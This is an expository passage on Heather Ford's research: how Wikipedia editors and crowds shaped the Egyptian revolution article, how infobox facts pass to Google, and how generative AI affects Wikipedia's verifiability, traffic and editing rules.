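President Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Within minutes, a crowd of newcomers arrived at the article and tried to recast the protests as a revolution. Readership rose from about 4,000 to 12,500 in an hour. Over the whole day, 125,000 people read the article and the number of editors rose from 25 to 84. Three experienced editors tried to hold off major changes while a discussion of the title began on the talk page. Two hours after the resignation, while the discussion was still going on, an editor called Tariqabjotu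 changed the title to "revolution". Four hours later, another editor changed the title of the article on Tunisia to match, which made the Egyptian title look more settled.

The crowd also kept changing the dates in the infobox, the panel of summary facts beside an article, from "25 January – ongoing" to "25 January – 11 February". Ford thought they wanted to establish that the protests were over and the revolution had succeeded. The new end date looks less certain now, because the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, took power in a coup in 2013 and still rules.

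Ocaasi, an American and one of the leading editors, told Ford that the new title was right because many reliable sources were by then using the word. She replied that the process mattered more to her than the answer, because in another case the sources might not be there, or a small faction might be trying to control the story. She is right that the discussion should have run its course, though it would probably have reached the same result.

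The sources, like the debate, were uneven. Ford writes in her summary of *Writing the Revolution* for the Next Big Idea Club that many editors described starting with live video and then searching Google for a written report to cite, because readers cannot easily look up a broadcast. Editors cited few local sources because most were in Arabic, which few of the leading editors knew. When editors wanted to know on 7 February who ran the Facebook group behind the protests, The Egyptian Liberal told them that he had just spoken to the man, which was useful evidence but impossible for readers to check.

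### From the infobox to Google

An infobox puts each fact beside a label such as "date" or "deaths", so programs can read it easily. In May 2012 Google announced its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things that it uses to answer searches directly. Google drew the facts from Wikipedia, the *CIA World Factbook* and Freebase, an open database. Wikidata, a database that both people and machines could read, started the same year, partly funded by Google. It gave the Egyptian revolution the identifier Q29198 so that programs could connect information about it from different places. Google later closed Freebase, and its data moved to Wikidata.

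A volunteer types a date into the infobox. Google's software copies it from there, or from Wikidata, into a panel beside the search results, and a voice assistant may read it aloud. Wikipedia readers can see a footnote, a "citation needed" tag or a warning that the article covers breaking news, but Google often leaves these out. For several years its panel on the revolution showed the words "Deaths section below" after the number of people killed. Google had copied them from Wikipedia, which had such a section, but they made no sense in the panel.

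Ford objected that Google profited from volunteers' work and often gave them too little credit. Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence requires credit for its text, but it gives editors little help with bare facts such as dates, which copyright does not generally protect. Anyone can dispute a date on Wikipedia, but Ford told Reimagining the Internet that people who find a mistake on Google can do nothing short of starting a movement about it. In a review of *Writing the Revolution*, Kolbe (2022) more cautiously calls Google "famously unresponsive" to people who report errors.

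### Who decides what happened

Ford names five influences on the historical record: Wikipedia's regular editors, the crowds drawn by the news, the sources, the data format and the event itself. In her account, a fact is a statement that people put forward as representing reality. It becomes stable when enough people, citations and software support it, though she cautions that this does not necessarily make it truer.

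Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the book's foreword, asked Ford whether The Egyptian Liberal's influence should alarm Wikipedia. She answered that individual editors were powerful but that Wikipedia had many safeguards against one person acting alone. Crowds worried her more, because the regular editors had given up. One editor did make the decisive change of title, which slightly complicates her answer, but he made it while a crowd was demanding it.

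Kolbe lists two other weaknesses that Ford found: algorithms remove traces of where facts came from, and a very small number of platforms, all hosted in the United States, have authority over what people know. Ford wanted those platforms to show where a claim came from and how settled it was, and she called for a public campaign on the importance of verifiability.

Ford's boldest argument is that Wikipedia helps to make events as well as describe them. Weller (2023), in *Toni Weller on Heather Ford's Writing the Revolution*, says the Wikipedia article turned protests into a revolution that the world then accepted. This probably gives Wikipedia too much credit, because news organisations were already using the word "revolution" and editors cited them for it. Ford wrote in The Conversation that young people won the information war without transforming the government. She has better evidence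 for what happened afterwards, when search engines repeated the title and dates that the crowd had wanted.

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Kolbe, a former co-editor-in-chief of The Signpost, thought it explained Wikipedia more clearly than any other book. Prospect's *How Wikipedia gets to define what's true online* (2022) called it "brilliant". Ford's web page for *Writing the Revolution* quotes Becky Hogge in the *Financial Times*, who compared the book to Georgina Born's study of the BBC and noticed that Ford questioned the editors' motives without condemning them.

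Reviewers' objections to *Writing the Revolution* were small. Zweig (2023) regretted that the book had no bibliography. Jankowski (2024) disputed Ford's statement that printed encyclopedias covered only the distant past, pointing out that *Britannica* had published a yearbook of recent events. He accepted that articles on breaking news were new but saw them as continuing an old effort to keep encyclopedias up to date. Ford does not appear to have replied to either reviewer in print.

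None of these reviewers objected that Ford was generalising from one article, and Jankowski urged other researchers to use the same method. The Signpost had made that objection in 2013 to a study of the article on Australia, and it applies here too. Ford calls Egypt "an anomaly", because it was the biggest news story in the United States in 2011 and Americans wanted to hear about people overthrowing a dictator. By contrast, her Kenyan cases had too few allies and too few sources that other editors would accept.

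She still thinks the Egyptian case is relevant to how Wikipedia covers the war in Ukraine and Taiwan's independence movement. This is reasonable when it comes to Google, because its software can copy an infobox on any subject. But one very unusual article cannot show whether crowds often overwhelm experienced editors. To find out, someone would have to compare many articles about breaking news, including ones that few people outside the country read.

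## Research on Wikipedia and generative AI at the University of Technology Sydney

### From head of discipline to professor

Ford led the digital and social media discipline at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) from 1 October 2020 to 31 July 2023, according to her UTS profile. She also coordinates the university's Data and AI Ethics Cluster and is an associate of its Centre for Media Transition, where Michael Davis, a frequent collaborator, works on misinformation. She became a full professor between July 2024, when UTS (2024) still called her an associate professor, and June 2025, when she advertised a doctoral scholarship under the new title.

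In 2023 she joined the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of researchers who study threats to reliable information. IPIE lists her as a member of its panel on the integrity of information about climate science.

### Wikipedia and the Order of Australia

In early work at UTS, Ford returned to the question of who gets a Wikipedia article. After the Australian honours list came out on 26 January 2021, Ford, the historian Tamson Pietsch and their colleague Kelly Tall asked in a blog post what part Wikipedia plays in deciding who receives an honour. They studied the Wikipedia pages of people in the Order of Australia, the country's main system of honours.

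An honours list is a useful check on Wikipedia's coverage because people outside Wikipedia compile it. If someone on the list has no article, editors can hardly argue that nobody considers the person important. But Wikipedia and the honours could influence each other, since an article may help a nomination and a medal gives journalists a reason to write about the recipient. The honours also have their own biases, so a close match between the list and Wikipedia's coverage would not mean that either was fair.

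In 2023, Ford and her colleagues asked the related question of "[w]hat kinds of women are favoured by Wikipedia" when editors create new articles (quoted in Jankowski, Ford and colleagues, 2025, *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research*). This goes further than her work with Wajcman on the shortage of women editors. A campaign could add thousands of biographies of women and still leave out most women whose work the press ignores.

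### Asking Wikipedians about generative AI

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has processed an enormous amount of text, a good deal of it from Wikipedia. The model composes an answer by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next.

In July 2023 Ford began a study of how generative AI might affect Wikipedia. She worked with Davis, computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu and research assistant Tim Koskie, with funding from the Wikimedia Research Fund. According to UTS, the team wanted to know whether Wikipedia's rules could cope with a flood of misinformation or vandalism, particularly outside the English version, and with readers turning to chatbots instead. They consulted AI experts and people in the Wikimedia movement, read the existing research and examined how Wikipedia vetted automated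 tools.

Ford and Davis went to Singapore in August 2023 to talk to volunteers at Wikimania. Davis wrote for UTS (2023) that many of them worried most about a gradual loss of commitment. If people no longer knew that an answer had come from Wikipedia, donations might fall, editors might leave and the articles would get worse. Later that year, however, Ford told an American audience that Wikimedians were generally optimistic. Some thought chatbots would help non-native speakers write in English, and some hoped Wikipedia could build a better language model, with answers that readers could check.

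The two accounts are compatible, because an editor can like the software and still fear for the site. We can't learn much from either about occasional editors, because people who travel to Singapore for a Wikipedia conference are unusually devoted to Wikipedia, as Davis noticed. The timing also limits both accounts, since in August 2023 few people had yet seen AI summaries at the top of their search results. As Koskie pointed out for UTS (2024), research on a disruption mostly has to come after it.

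The study finished in October 2024. Ford presented a paper and a talk on editors' concerns in late 2025, and Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces her summary, which has five headings:

- **Reliability.** AI could fill Wikipedia with biased or invented claims that editors would struggle to check.
- **Equality.** The tools do not cover every language, and a small version of Wikipedia has so few editors that software could take over much of the work.
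- **Exploitation.** AI companies make money from open content and from the volunteers who produce it.
- **Sustainability.** People may turn to AI for information and stop using Wikipedia.
- **Verifiability.** When a claim loses its link to a source, readers cannot check it or help to correct it. Bad information could then spread well beyond Wikipedia and even cause "model collapse", in which AI models get worse because they learn from other models' output.

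*TSM-Bench* (2026), in which other researchers test software for detecting AI-written text in Wikipedia edits, cites the project's page on Wikimedia's research site.

### Verifiability as a power to object

Ford had already set out the argument about verifiability in "Is the Web Eating Itself?", a 2023 lecture at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ethan Zuckerman, who hosted her, published a detailed account of the lecture on his blog.

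Ford began with how people look things up. Google's knowledge graph had already replaced many lists of search results with a single answer, but it still copied that answer from somewhere. A language model predicts likely words from everything it has processed, so a sentence it produces may have no particular source.

Ford divided Wikipedia's verifiability rule into readers' right to information with a meaningful source and editors' responsibility to provide one. Readers need to know where a claim came from to dispute it. They can then check whether the source is wrong or the editor misread it, and change the article. Zuckerman was struck by this view of citation, because academics usually think of citation as a way of giving credit.

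Ford gave the example of Brian Hood, the mayor of a small city near Melbourne, whom ChatGPT repeatedly described as guilty of a financial fraud that he had in fact exposed. Hood was considering a defamation suit against OpenAI, whereas on Wikipedia he could have pointed out that the claim had no source and asked editors to remove it.

This is a more favourable view of verifiability than the one in Ford's earlier research. Editors had used the same rule against the Makmende article and the surr recordings, and had rejected Messer-Kruse's corrections despite his expertise. The power to challenge a claim belongs mainly to people with sources that other editors will accept. Even this limited power is more than Hood had, and the argument holds for a reader in his position.

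In her book, Ford had proposed a campaign for verifiability, which she then extended to chatbots and voice assistants. She wanted these systems to show their sources, flag information that nobody can verify, and steer away from it. She also wanted open licences to signal to AI companies that a text is public knowledge and should stay traceable, and she wanted openness redefined to put the people who produce information ahead of software developers.

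She also criticised Wikimedia. Much of the data in Wikidata had no proper citation. Wikidata's CC0 terms waive all rights, so a company can use the data without mentioning Wikidata. Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service that supplies Wikimedia content to Google and others, gave customers little guidance on citation.

### Traffic since ChatGPT

Some researchers think the fears for Wikipedia's survival are overstated. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, studied 12 language versions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's launch. Bayer (2024), in *ChatGPT did not kill Wikipedia, but might have reduced its growth*, lists their four measures as page views, unique visitors, edits and editors. ChatGPT was available in six of the languages but not the others, which helped the team separate its effect from changes across all of Wikipedia.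 They found no fall in use, only slower growth where people had ChatGPT. King's College London (2025), in *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers*, repeated this conclusion but warned about companies copying the site in bulk.

More recent figures are worse. Davis reported for UTS (2025) that human page views across Wikimedia's sites had dropped 8 per cent in a year. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that visitors to Wikipedia fell 23 per cent over the three years to March 2025, and some big news sites lost more than 30 per cent. Bot activity rose 50 per cent in 2025, according to Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026). Bots cost Wikipedia more to serve than human readers do.

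These findings conflict less than they seem to. The King's College team first released its study in May 2024, before AI summaries had become a normal part of Google searches, so it mostly measured the effect of a separate website that people had to choose to visit. The later figures have no comparison group, and the decline could have causes other than AI. Some bots also imitate human readers, so the count of human traffic depends partly on how many of these bots Wikimedia detects.

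The volunteers in Singapore feared that readers would leave first and that donors and editors would then follow. There is now fair evidence that readers are leaving, but an 8 per cent fall in page views does not establish that donors and editors are following.

### AI-written articles and the rules against them

The best evidence on verifiability comes from Wiki Education, an American non-profit whose programmes bring in about 19 per cent of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a check of 3,078 articles for AI-written text. The check flagged 178, or about 6 per cent, and about half the staff spent a month in 2025 reviewing them. More than two-thirds failed verification. A typical sentence sounded plausible and cited a real source on the right subject, but the source did not contain the information.

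This is close to what Ford had warned about, and it is harder to spot than an invented book because the footnote looks sound until someone reads the source. The figures are limited because people also make bad citations, and Wiki Education did not report a matching check of articles written without AI. Its participants also had more guidance than most newcomers, so 6 per cent may not be typical of Wikipedia. Even so, Wiki Education now tells people never to paste a chatbot's output into an article.

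*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of an AI tool on Korean Wikipedia, reports that other estimates also show AI text making up a growing share of new articles. It also describes research by Zhou and colleagues, who found that experienced editors could rely on their unwritten knowledge of Wikipedia's norms, while newcomers often had to make important editorial decisions before learning them. Ford and Geiger had seen much the same difficulty in Nairobi, where AI was not involved.

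English Wikipedia's editors have tightened their rules quickly. By January 2026, as Bjork-James explains, they had told people not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. Administrators could speedily delete an unreviewed AI page if it contained a chatbot's message to its user, references to works that did not exist or nonsensical citations. Jimmy Wales said that month, "We don't ban the use of AI." But on 20 March the editors voted for a policy that, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, prohibits using a language model to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. One of these lets editors ask for basic copyedits to their own writing.

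Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, warned in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* that an invented claim could start a "feedback loop", because other AI systems copy Wikipedia. The ban should discourage careless editors, but the signs that justify speedy deletion would miss many of the articles that Wiki Education found, because their sources were real. The ban also covers only English Wikipedia, while Ford's concern about equality was mainly for smaller versions. In her lecture she gave the example of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. It has the second-largest number of articles, and automated scripts produced almost all of them.

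AI can also help check articles. Bjork-James describes an experiment in which Tilman Bayer, who writes about research for The Signpost, had GPT-5 look for errors in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page each day. Over a month it suggested 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. That is impressive because these are some of Wikipedia's most carefully edited articles, though an experienced editor still had to sort the real errors from the rest. The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy likewise favours tools that help editors over tools that write articles.

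Chatbots have changed since Ford's lecture and now often cite Wikipedia, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), but people visit the listed sources only half as often after reading an AI overview. The citations are part of what Ford asked for. Someone who follows a link to Wikipedia can correct the article, and a chatbot that searches the web may pick up the correction. The main remaining problem is that few people follow the links, so most don't check whether the cited article supports the answer.

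### Redesigning AI answer systems

Ford's Future Fellowship deals with this problem more directly. The Australian Research Council announced it in July 2024, with more than a million dollars in funding. Its subject is "AI answer systems", Ford's term for chatbots such as ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. CREDS, a UTS education research centre, included the project summary in its notice *Congratulations to Associate Professor Heather Ford*. The summary argues that these systems give information that is often biased and "almost always stripped of its human origins", and that people trust them too much because they seem to be above human prejudice.

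The project has three parts. Ford plans to first map how people contribute knowledge at each stage of building and running an AI model. She will then work with others to imagine different designs. Finally, she will use the redesigned products to teach critical AI literacy, the ability to understand and question what an AI system produces.

In *PhD scholarship to "reimagine AI answer systems for critical AI literacy in Australia"* (Ford, 2025), she offered a doctoral student 37,000 dollars a year to join the project. She suggested studying how different groups come to trust a chatbot, which Australian datasets these systems rely on and who maintains them, and how libraries could help the public understand AI. She also wanted designs that kept greenhouse gas emissions low.

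Ford's public descriptions of the fellowship so far contain plans and questions, but no findings. She wrote the summary when chatbots seldom gave sources, and "almost always" is now too strong. The harder task is to design an answer that makes people want to look at its sources. To show that a new design works, she would need to measure whether its users check more claims or catch more errors. Users' reports that they had learned something about AI would not be enough.

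### The manifesto and its reception

In July 2025 Ford and nine other researchers launched a manifesto for research on Wikipedia and its sister projects. It grew out of a June 2024 meeting in Brisbane that was part of wikihistories, a project on how Wikipedia presents Australia's story. In *Heather Ford on Why Critical Wikipedia Research Is More Important Than Ever*, Ford (2025) traced the manifesto further back, to a 2010 conference in Bangalore that led to the book containing "The Missing Wikipedians". She had learned there that "critical" research meant taking Wikipedia seriously, not being negative about it.

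The manifesto's main idea is that Wikimedia has become infrastructure that search engines, chatbots and other services depend on. Under its ten principles, researchers should follow Wikimedia's data as it moves through these services and find out who benefits. They should examine the power of the Wikimedia Foundation, compare Wikipedia's policies with what editors do, and avoid treating the English version as all of Wikipedia. They should also remember that they are studying groups of people as well as text.

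Computer scientists often train models on Wikipedia as "ground truth", a set of answers they assume to be correct. Jankowski and colleagues object that its data is partial and keeps changing. For example, a crowd gave the Egyptian revolution an end date in 2011, and a model could learn that date as a plain fact.

The first principle, "Map the dispossession of the commons", is more debatable. Jankowski and colleagues say that Google and other companies "recaptured this gift" when they took Wikimedia's data without credit, but Wikipedia's licence has always allowed commercial use. Ford's older complaint about missing credit and errors that readers cannot correct is fairer, and it would be just as strong if the companies made no money. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the Commons and the New AI Knowledge Loop* raises a similar concern, that Wikimedia could become a "dark commons" that everyone uses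 and nobody sees. It recommends that Wikimedia be less defensive and take part in decisions about how AI systems are run.

The Signpost covered the manifesto in that month's research column, *Knowledge manipulation on Russia's Wikipedia fork* (2025), by Smallbones, E mln e and colleagues. In a short, friendly review, E mln e noted that research already existed on some of the topics, including the effect of language models on the commons, and thought the manifesto would encourage more.

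In the same column, Bayer criticised much more harshly a paper by Zachary McDowell and Matthew Vetter, who argued that Wikidata's CC0 terms help companies to exploit volunteers. Bayer objected that they had no evidence of how much Wikidata material Google used. Ford had made a similar complaint about CC0 in her lecture, so the objection partly applies to her too. A reader called Rhododendrites replied that such evidence would be hard to find, and that companies treated everything as if it were CC0, whatever the licence required. If companies do ignore licence terms, Ford has less reason to hope that better licences would influence AI companies.

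A sharper dispute followed in August over the Wikimedia Foundation's guidance for researchers studying Wikipedia's neutrality. *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (UTS, 2025) criticised the Foundation for expecting any criticism to come with suggestions for improvement, and argued that researchers should be free to publish uncomfortable findings. In *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2025), Ford objected to an institution setting limits on the people who hold it to account, though she did not consider Wikipedia's lack of neutrality a failure.

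The guidance cannot stop anyone from publishing, and the Foundation had paid for Ford's study of generative AI. But researchers who hope for a grant from the same fund have a reason to follow the guidance.
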